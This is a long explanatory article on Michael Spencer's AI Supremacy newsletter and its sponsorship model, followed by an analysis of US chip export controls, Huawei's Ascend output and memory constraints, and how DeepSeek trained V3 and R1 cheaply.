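# Michael Spencer's AI Supremacy newsletter on the US–China AI race and chips

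## The newsletter, its author and the terms of the chip dispute

*AI Supremacy* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) that Michael Spencer publishes on Substack, a platform for email newsletters and paid subscriptions. It covers AI companies, products, research papers and investment, as well as the rivalry between the United States and China. Much of that rivalry is over semiconductors, on which Spencer has also run two newsletters. The United States restricts sales to China of the chips that run advanced AI and the machines that make them. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, are designing replacements. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones despite working with less powerful hardware.

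### Spencer and AI Supremacy

Spencer calls himself an "analyst, curator, researcher and emerging tech observer" in his profile on Reletter, a newsletter directory for advertisers. The profile, in the *AI Supremacy* entry, ends "Self-made, no PhD. Strong opinions." An older version, in the *Michael Spencer* entry, uses "amateur futurist" instead and mentions that LinkedIn twice named him a Top Voice, a badge it gives to prominent contributors.

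In *Michael Kevin Spencer*, an undated page for potential sponsors, Spencer writes that he curates and covers technology news, and he lists AI and quantum computing among his subjects. He does not present himself as a chip engineer or a China specialist. On a question such as how many chips Huawei can make, he is therefore likely to select and interpret other people's figures more often than he produces his own.

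The newsletter began around 2021. In late November 2026 Reletter counted 1,043 issues over five years and listed the newsletter as daily, though that count averages about four issues a week. Some issues are free and the rest go only to paying subscribers. Reletter marked three of the five newest issues at that date as paid. Two of the five were about Anthropic's stock market flotation, and there was one each on the AI economy and Nvidia's falling share price, new features in the Claude app, and personal assistants. None had China in its title.

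The newsletter's size is harder to establish. The recommendation site upcarta's entry for *AI Supremacy* preserves an old Substack description that gives it "tens of thousands of readers". Spencer told sponsors that within a year and a half it had become the 35th-highest earner in Substack's technology section. His LinkedIn profile listed 210,000 followers at one point and 235,000 in a version carried by SideStack, a newsletter directory, in May 2025. LinkedIn followers are a loose measure of readership, and neither figure measures how many people pay for the newsletter.

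Spencer does not write all of it. Reletter names twelve other contributors, three of whom cover Chinese technology.

### The chip newsletters and their siblings

Spencer set up *Semiconductor Things* to solve what he calls the "pain point" of keeping up with news on AI chips, semiconductors and data centres. In May 2024, Reletter counted 216 issues and described the newsletter as twice weekly. Its later count, apparently from the end of that year, was 231, so the actual pace had dropped to about two issues a month.

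The issues of that autumn are news digests with long, crowded titles. They cover geopolitics and the earnings of companies that AI hardware depends on, including TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips; ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them; and SK Hynix, a South Korean memory producer. One title ends with the claim that the United States "playing the 'Taiwan Card' could hurt both China and Taiwan". Another issue is subtitled "TSMC is the real picks and shovels of Generative AI, not Nvidia". The phrase refers to the gold rush, when people who sold tools did better than most miners. Commentators usually apply it to Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, but Spencer applies it to TSMC, which manufactures them.

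*Semiconductor Reports* is the higher tier of the same newsletter. Spencer describes it as a place for "deep dives" into the chip industry, specializing in Taiwan affairs. Its Reletter entry lists 128 issues, the latest three from spring 2025. One is about Google's in-house AI chip and another about President Trump's visit to the Middle East. The third, "Huawei and SMIC gain as U.S. Chip Export Controls tighten", deals more directly with export controls than his other chip posts. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture its chips. According to the post's subtitle, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 910D chip "may compete favorably" with Nvidia's H100. The entry showed nothing newer in June 2026, so *Semiconductor Reports* seems to be inactive, and readers have to look in *AI Supremacy* itself for Spencer's chip coverage since then.

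Spencer has several other newsletters. *BigTech and AI* follows large technology companies, most of them American. Reletter lists 91 issues and gives the newsletter's web address as "chinasuperpowers", which suggests that he first registered it for a newsletter on China. *BigTech and AI* occasionally covers China. A February 12, 2025 post on its home page, about Apple's partnership with the Chinese company Alibaba, has a subtitle that begins "DeepSeek is changing China's AI scene, and it shows."

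*Artificial Intelligence Learning* is for definitions and short guides. In a free post there from about September 2025, Spencer introduced a new model in Alibaba's Qwen series. He called the post "a bit of a stub article", admitted he had little to say about the model, and named DeepSeek's next reasoning model, R2, as one of two releases he was really waiting for. The passage, which appears in Reletter's entry for *Artificial Intelligence Learning*, is typical of his informal style and shows that he was still routinely following Chinese releases months after the excitement over DeepSeek had passed. He also publishes another newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Report*, on LinkedIn.

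### Who pays for it

Spencer earns income from both subscriptions and sponsors. In a later version of his sponsor page, titled *Michael Kevin Spencer*, he offers AI startups in their first year a $549 package with one top advertising slot in *AI Supremacy* and one in the LinkedIn newsletter. He tells advertisers that most of his readers are software engineers, managers and executives, working in technology, finance, sales and marketing. A post on export controls therefore reaches many people who want to know how the rules will affect companies and share prices.

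Spencer also sells company profiles, which he calls "Corporate Brand Deep Dives", from $2,500 each. The company sends him its origin story, public relations talking points, quotations, funding details and pictures. He spends six to twelve hours or more on an article of 2,000 to 5,000 words and publishes it in *AI Supremacy*. He writes that he keeps "full editorial control" and describes the result as journalism with "elements of being a quasi-sponsored post".

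Both descriptions can be accurate. A company that pays for an article and supplies its raw material has some influence over it even if it never sees a draft, and Spencer also expects the company to pay to advertise the piece. The offer is mainly for early-stage AI startups but open to other technology companies. It matters most for how to read his profiles of individual firms. It matters much less for his posts on Huawei or American trade policy, and nothing on the sponsor page connects those posts with a paying client.

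### Free and paid posts on China and chips

Most of Spencer's recent chip writing is for paying subscribers. Reletter lists six issues from the two semiconductor newsletters, including the one on Huawei and SMIC. It marks all six as paid and shows only their titles and subtitles.

ElevenReader, an app that reads articles aloud, lists three further pieces, all from 2025. *Is DeepSeek the new DeepMind?* came out on January 27, at the height of the excitement over DeepSeek. *China's Technological Advantage* followed two days later, and *Why Memory Defines AI Hardware Supremacy* came out in September. Each entry consists of a title and a sentence or two of description. The audio of the DeepSeek piece lasts one minute, too short for much more than an introduction.

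All three entries carry Spencer's name, but guests may have written the second and third articles. *AI Supremacy* publishes guest work often enough that Spencer wrote a guide for contributors, and the app may list a guest's post under the newsletter owner's name. It therefore isn't safe to attribute the arguments in those two articles to him.

Everything attributed to Spencer from here on comes from titles, subtitles and a few opening lines, not from any complete post on China or chips. These show which subjects he chose and when, and occasionally contain a flat claim, like the one about TSMC. They leave out his reasons, his evidence and any qualifications he made later in the post, and headlines are often bolder than the articles beneath them. Any summary of his position on export controls would therefore be guesswork.

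### Terms of the dispute

**Compute** is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing enormous amounts of data through it, and running the model uses those numbers to answer requests. A laboratory with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. For this reason, David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called compute the factor "likely" to decide the contest between the United States and China.

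Others doubt that it is so decisive. Substack's *DeepSeek, unstacked*, a round-up of its writers' views on DeepSeek in early 2025, includes the question of why American companies should spend $500 billion on data centres if a Chinese laboratory can do more with less. It also includes a reply from the newsletter and podcast *ChinaTalk* that cheaper models do not remove the advantage of having more compute, because a country that is short of it must choose between uses such as cyber capabilities and cancer research.

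An **AI chip** is a processor built for the arithmetic AI models use, which is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands in parallel. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is a common point of comparison, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. In 2026 Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. Power per chip is only part of the comparison, because a buyer can link many weaker chips together, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

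**Export controls** are US rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government licence to do so. In this dispute they apply to advanced chips, which limits what China can buy now, and to the machines for making them, which limits what it can learn to manufacture. Governments can also loosen these rules. McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than any it had allowed there before.

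**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver data, and without HBM it would spend much of its time waiting. A country that can make processors but cannot get enough HBM therefore cannot make many good AI chips. Early US controls concentrated on processors, and Chinese firms kept buying HBM in very large quantities. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the rules of December 2024 were the first to restrict advanced HBM for China as a whole.

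The remaining terms concern models, and they matter here because models cross borders far more easily than chips do.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or "weights", of an **open-weight model**, though the developer need not publish the training data or the full method. DeepSeek's V3.2, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his weblog, is a 690-gigabyte file with 685 billion parameters, and its licence allows almost any use. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change it or cut off a user, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

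A **reasoning model** works through a problem in steps before it gives an answer. Developers train it on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming puzzles, and reward correct answers. In a passage Willison quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains that models trained this way spontaneously start to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their work. DeepSeek's R1, the best-known Chinese example, appeared on January 20, 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's iPhone app overtook ChatGPT within a week. Reasoning also shifts some of the demand for chips from training to use, since a model that writes out pages of working needs more compute for each question.

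**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of questions, then trains a second, usually smaller, model to give similar answers. Because this requires only the strong model's outputs, a developer can distill even a closed model that is available online, with or without its owner's consent. Open-weight reasoning models make distillation easier because their outputs include reasoning steps as well as answers. One contributor to Substack's round-up, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw R1 as an instant reasoning upgrade for small models everywhere. Distillation complicates a policy that relies on chips because it lets one laboratory acquire, with relatively little compute, some of the abilities that another used a great deal of compute to produce.

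## US chip export controls and Huawei's response

Spencer's most direct comment on the export controls is his 2025 headline about Huawei and SMIC gaining as the controls tighten. The headline does not show whether he wants the controls kept, tightened or dropped, since someone can believe that they help Huawei at home and still favour them.

He wrote in a subtitle that he expected the Ascend 910D in May 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Set to Test New Ascend 910D AI Chip* (2025), published on April 28, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei was preparing to test the chip and expected the first samples in late May at the earliest. The chips expected in May were therefore test samples rather than a finished product. The comparison with Nvidia's H100 reflected Huawei's hope that the 910D could replace some of Nvidia's high-end processors.

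Spencer wrote only that the 910D "may" compete, but he was too optimistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, names the older 910C as Huawei's most capable AI chip of 2025. It estimates that even the Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 flagship, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

It is harder to judge whether Huawei and SMIC have gained. That depends on what the rules stopped them from buying and what they managed to make instead.

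### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In 2019, before it restricted China as a whole, the United States blocked exports of advanced chips to Huawei. According to Fortune (2022), this left the company without the processors it needed for its best smartphones. The United States later put SMIC on the Entity List, which bars companies from receiving advanced American technology without a licence. By September 2022 it had also asked Nvidia and AMD to stop sending their top AI chips to China.

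The October 2022 rules extended these limits to all of China and covered chipmaking machines as well as chips. An AI chip needed a licence if it crossed both the threshold for arithmetic speed and the threshold for exchanging data with other chips, which was 600 gigabytes per second. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of defending its "technological hegemony".

Nvidia complied by slowing the connections between chips without reducing their computing speed. Its A800 was an A100, the company's leading chip before the H100, with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with the link speed cut from 900 to 400. Both stayed under one of the two thresholds, so Nvidia could sell them freely. Slower links are a handicap in training, when thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but good engineers can work around much of it. DeepSeek trained its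 V3 model on H800s.

In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test, so a chip's computing speed alone was enough to require a licence, and sales of the A800 and H800 ended. The new rules also counted performance per square millimetre, to stop companies from replacing one large restricted chip with several small ones.

The update also hurt Chinese chip designers. Rhodium Group, a research firm, said American designers losing the Chinese market could take some comfort in this. Rhodium thought the outcome would depend on whether SMIC and another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, could learn to make advanced chips, which the update also made harder. Normally, US export law applies to a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up a certain share of its value. For some lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, the government cut that share to zero, so a single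 American component was enough. It exempted countries with equivalent controls. The provision mattered most to the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

### Huawei's phone and SMIC's 7-nanometre process

Huawei had already shown that SMIC could make more advanced chips than the US rules intended to allow. In August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 5G modem built into its main processor. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processor, and SMIC manufactured it on a 7-nanometre process. Years of US controls had pushed Huawei out of the 5G phone business, and CSIS called the phone a dramatic return.

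The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, not a measurement of any part of the chip. A lower number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. But the US intended its 2022 rules to stop China at around 14 nanometres, and SMIC was clearly past that.

SMIC managed this without the most advanced lithography machines, which China cannot buy, by using an older type to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer of the chips on each silicon wafer work. This is tolerable for a small phone processor, but an AI chip needs much larger pieces of silicon, which are more likely to contain defects. The Mate 60 Pro therefore proved that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but not that it could make large AI chips cheaply or in great numbers.

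### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's refusals

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rules. Its arithmetic rating is about half the limit, but its memory is faster than the H100's because the rules set no limit on memory speed. The H20 is therefore poor for training large models but good for running them, since a chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each word of an answer. Reasoning models made such a chip more valuable because their answers are long.

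The Trump administration blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed course in July. By the time of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that summer, Nvidia could sell the chip if it paid the government a 15% fee.

According to the South China Morning Post, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, delivered the news of the July approval in person in Beijing, and Chinese authorities opened a security investigation soon after he left that amounted to an import ban. In September they barred China's large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips.

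Observers disagreed about what the ban meant. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, took it as a sign that China's chip industry had advanced far enough to stop depending on American designs. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* pointed out that the ban came amid a run of confident Chinese announcements, just before a call between Presidents Xi and Trump on trade, and treated the announcements as bargaining.

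Later events fit the sceptical reading better. Beijing did not entirely reject the H200 when Trump offered it, though a government confident in its domestic supply would have had little reason to let any in. The H200 matches the H100 in computing power and has more memory. Washington began to consider licences case by case in January 2026 and had approved a wider group of buyers by July, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that almost nothing had been delivered. In August China admitted the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

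The opening was brief. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. The US government had issued new export rules the day before Kress's announcement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

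Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which together provide roughly 9% of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. A few more quarters of similar sales would have added noticeably to China's supply.

### More chips and more power

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in April 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks so that they work almost like one machine. Nvidia's equivalent at the time, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips in a single rack. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis judged in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) that Huawei's system competes directly with Nvidia's and is ahead on some measures.

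AI News (2025) gave the total compute of Huawei's system as 300 petaflops, or 300 million billion calculations per second. Nvidia's rack reaches about 180 petaflops at the same numerical precision. Estimates usually put power use at about 560 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Total compute (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
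| Compute per chip (petaflops) | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Power (kilowatts, approximate) | 560 | 145 |
| Compute per kilowatt (petaflops) | 0.54 | 1.24 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 1.7 times the compute of Nvidia's rack, but it needs more than five times as many chips and almost four times as much electricity. Nvidia's rack provides 2.3 times as much compute per kilowatt. The 560 kilowatts that one CloudMatrix uses could power nearly four Nvidia racks, which would provide about 700 petaflops instead of 300.

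The supply of chips may be a bigger problem than electricity, since China has been adding generating capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If they had all been 910Cs, they would have filled about 2,080 of these systems, with the combined compute of 250,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nvidia sold around 4.5 million AI chips of various kinds that year.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, costs $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide about the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed can matter more than arithmetic for running models. In practice, Huawei's chips probably fall further short of Nvidia's than their specifications suggest, because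 Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of its chips' capacity.

### What limits Huawei's output

SMIC's output is one limit on how many chips Huawei can connect. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei still relied on SMIC for all its high-volume chips, including Ascends and phone processors, and that too few of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked. Huawei was preparing to run its own factories, which would add capacity and let it improve the manufacturing process directly.

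Huawei has also changed its designs to suit SMIC. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. Many of these reportedly came from TSMC, although the United States had barred TSMC in 2020 from making chips for Huawei. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this because smaller pieces are less likely to have defects.

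High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit in 2026. The US restricted it in December 2024, partly to hold back Huawei's Ascend chips, and CSIS notes that the rules also cover less advanced HBM when the buyer or intended use is a concern. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to mass-produce HBM.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and its breakdown of their memory shows how tight the supply is. Half, about 750,000, will probably use slower, more ordinary memory, which Huawei can buy from CXMT. About 430,000 will be older 910Cs that use up Samsung HBM Huawei stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in afterwards. Another 80,000 will use other smuggled HBM. That leaves about 240,000, or 16%, with Chinese HBM. These are estimates from a supply-chain model, and Epoch AI calls the precise mix uncertain, though its total agrees with the *Wall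 Street Journal*'s report of Huawei's plans.

Huawei has clearly gained. Its output has almost doubled in a year, while the export controls have kept Nvidia, its main competitor, out of much of the Chinese market. To that extent, Spencer's headline was right. But Huawei is still small compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that 2026 production will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's figure is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimate.

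Growth in China's memory supply will not close that gap soon. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios shows that if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, it would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

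### The dispute over whether the controls work

Within a year, critics were dismissing the controls. Two weeks after the Mate 60 Pro appeared, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". They judged the rules against the government's stated aim of limiting China's ability to make the most advanced chips. They had good grounds in September 2023, when SMIC was producing at 7 nanometres and Nvidia was legally selling the H800. The update five weeks later ended the H800 sales, so their verdict applies only to the first version of the rules.

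A broader criticism is that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei. Their money then pays for better Huawei chips, and their programmers learn Huawei's software. A Brookings article made this argument and concluded that cutting off American chips will weaken America's lead in AI. An article in American Affairs went further and declared the whole strategy of cutting off access to key technologies a failure, because Chinese officials and companies had organized an effective response. Huang took a similar position to these critics, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a "disservice to our country", though his company stood to gain the most from selling there.

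Defenders of the controls start from the amount of compute each country has. In June 2026, David Feith testified that the best Nvidia chips were well ahead of Huawei's and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He attributed a significant part of the gap to the controls. McGuire argues that China needs both good chips and very large numbers of them, since the compute used to train a leading model has grown more than fourfold a year since 2018. On ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he rejected Huang's statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire, who worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, has a stake in the policy too.

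Much of what the two sides say is compatible. China can build a larger chip industry because of the controls and still fall further behind in compute, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that it is doing both. The main disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and it rejected the H20 when Washington offered it in 2025, so more American sales probably would not have kept it dependent for long. Critics of the controls can reply that China rejected the H20 because it had learned from years of sudden bans not to rely on American suppliers.

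They also disagree about timing. A large American lead in compute until 2030 is worth a stronger Huawei afterwards if the next few years of AI development matter most. In a longer contest, the Chinese industry that develops under the controls may matter more than the temporary shortage. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but it will not use this method in its AI chips until 2030, so the long-term case against the controls cannot be settled yet.

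Smuggling and evasion make it harder to judge the controls. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in the early controls. He argues that the controls can still help the United States if it prevents large-scale chip smuggling and stops Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to American chips, according to CSIS. The early results were poor on both counts. Many of the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2025 contained Taiwanese silicon and South Korean memory, so they were evidence more of leaks in the controls than of Chinese self-sufficiency. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of its stockpile of these parts in 2026. From 2027, its output will depend much more on what SMIC and CXMT can make and on how much foreign memory still gets through.

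## The DeepSeek releases of December 2024 and January 2025

Spencer published *Is DeepSeek the new DeepMind?* on January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 a week earlier, and V3, the model R1 was built on, a month earlier. In the subtitle, Spencer wrote that AI supremacy "isn't just about compute or U.S. leadership" and that what counts is making models more efficient and more accessible to everyone.

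*How DeepSeek Caught Silicon Valley Off Guard* (2025), also under Spencer's name, followed three days later. Its subtitle refers to many open questions about whether and how cheaper models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would disrupt Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It treats DeepSeek as one of several cheap Chinese rivals but contains no forecast. *AI Supremacy* had been covering those rivals for some time. *Is Alibaba's Qwen the Open-Source AI Winner?* (2024) appeared there six weeks before V3, though a guest may have written it.

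It is less clear who wrote the newsletter's other DeepSeek pieces. ElevenReader lists *In the Wake of DeepSeek* under Spencer's name, but The China Report's summary of the piece, which has the same title, credits the reporting to Xinrou Shu and Ivy Yang. Guests may also have written two later pieces. *DeepSeek and Tencent Bundle* (2025), published in March, describes DeepSeek as speeding up AI adoption in China. *Was DeepSeek Such a Big Deal?* (2025), a retrospective published in August, promises to cut through "the media noise".

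### The two releases and Nvidia's fall

DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024 (Liu, Qu and Jia, 2025, *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI*). The company belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Before that month, few people in AI had talked about DeepSeek, even in China. R1 followed on January 20, 2025, and by the morning of January 27, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's US App Store (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*).

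Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% that day, TSMC's by 12% and AMD's by 6%. Most commentators blamed DeepSeek, reasoning that if good models need fewer chips, Nvidia will sell fewer. But in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and he asked why Wall Street had taken a week to react to R1.

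DeepSeek had published the figure that alarmed investors, a training cost of about $5.6 million, even earlier, with V3. By January 27, more people were paying attention. The app was now a hit, and Marc Andreessen, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, had posted about R1 the day before. Attention alone can move a share price, so DeepSeek could still have been the trigger despite the delay, but the delay makes it unlikely that investors had just learned something new about the cost of AI. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered about a month later, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

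### How V3 kept training cheap

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional "dense" model uses all of its parameters for every token. V3 is instead a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a congressional committee that V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, or about 5.5%.

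The saving is easy to estimate, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to its technical report. Training therefore needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many for the same text. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since a dense model of that size would probably have been better than V3. The design also doesn't save memory, because all 671 billion parameters have to be loaded in case the router selects them.

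Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists DeepSeek's improvements to this design as one of three techniques behind V3's efficiency. Another is multi-head latent attention, which compresses the model's record of the text it has already read, so the chip has less data to move while the model writes an answer. The third is multi-token prediction, in which V3 learned to predict further ahead as well as the next token, the usual training target, and so learned more from the same text.

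DeepSeek had already introduced the attention technique with V2 in May 2024, according to Spuler's *DeepSeek Training and Inference Optimization Research*. Epoch AI sees the innovations as part of a general pattern in which better methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, a lab matching a model from 18 months earlier should expect to spend about a fifth as much.

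### How R1 learned to reason

R1 began as V3's base model, which DeepSeek then trained by reinforcement learning, the technical name for rewarding correct answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem. A program marks each attempt, and DeepSeek scores it against the rest of the group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If the model makes four attempts and gets one right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this over many problems.

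This procedure is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older methods usually train a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves computation. But if every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, so the base model has to succeed some of the time.

Attempts in which the model checks its work or tries another approach reach the right answer more often, so GRPO training favours them. DeepSeek first tried this training without worked examples, on a model it called R1-Zero. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%, according to DeepSeek's R1 report. However, its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

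For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a small set of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 more examples, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, identified the spread of this kind of training as the year's main development and R1 as its start. DeepSeek published a training method along with the model, whereas OpenAI had not disclosed the method behind its earlier reasoning model, o1.

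### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's V3 report counts 2,788,000 hours of work by H800 chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS repeated the calculation in testimony to Congress in April 2025:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5,576,000

The $2 is an assumed rental price. It makes little difference, since $1.50 would give $4.2 million and $3 would give $8.4 million.

The number of hours is believable too, and gives no reason to suspect that DeepSeek hid a bigger run. Spreading V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations over those hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision, where the chip is rated about twice as fast, so this speed was well within the chip's capacity.

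The costs left out of the figure matter much more. The figure covers only one successful training run. Sun (2025), in *RELATED VIEWINGS*, a repost of the Substack round-up, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who lists salaries and the experiments before the final run among the missing costs. Lambert also lists electricity, though a rental price would normally cover that.

The largest omission from the famous figure is the chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in them, about 90 times that figure, and had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The Hopper family includes weaker versions made for China as well as the H100, so this does not mean 50,000 H100s. If all of them had been as fast as an H800 and available, they could have finished V3's training in 56 hours. DeepSeek shared resources with High-Flyer, and SemiAnalysis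 does not count every chip as DeepSeek's own, but the company had access to far more hardware than the final run needed.

The figure also excludes R1. But Sun applied it to R1, and more than a year later Fortune (2026) still gave $6 million as the cost of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The figure is useful for comparing V3's final training run with another lab's, but it is a poor estimate of what a newcomer would have to spend to build V3 or R1.

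### What observers made of DeepSeek

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The Sputnik comparison captures the surprise, but Sputnik was a state project and DeepSeek was privately funded. The writer JS Tan, whom Sun quotes, thought DeepSeek had succeeded "in spite of" China's innovation system. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu described a lab with no commercial strategy and a hedge fund next door that could pay for whatever it needed. Few Chinese labs had that freedom, so DeepSeek's success was weak evidence about the rest.

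Other commentators drew conclusions about American policy from DeepSeek's releases. *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argued that Washington had built its AI strategy on controlling advanced chips and that DeepSeek had shown cutting-edge AI no longer depended exclusively on them. Allen found "some merit" in parts of the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry. But he told Congress that a claim often made alongside it, that leading models no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips, was wrong.

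The hardware DeepSeek used supports Allen's distinction. Its use of H800s shows that the first version of the US rules had a gap, but it is little evidence of how the company would have managed without good American chips.

Some of the best evidence that compute still mattered came from China. On January 26, the day before the market fell, dozens of Chinese researchers, investors and industry insiders met privately to discuss DeepSeek. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they still expected strong demand for compute. They had no interest in defending American export controls and every reason to celebrate if chips had stopped mattering.

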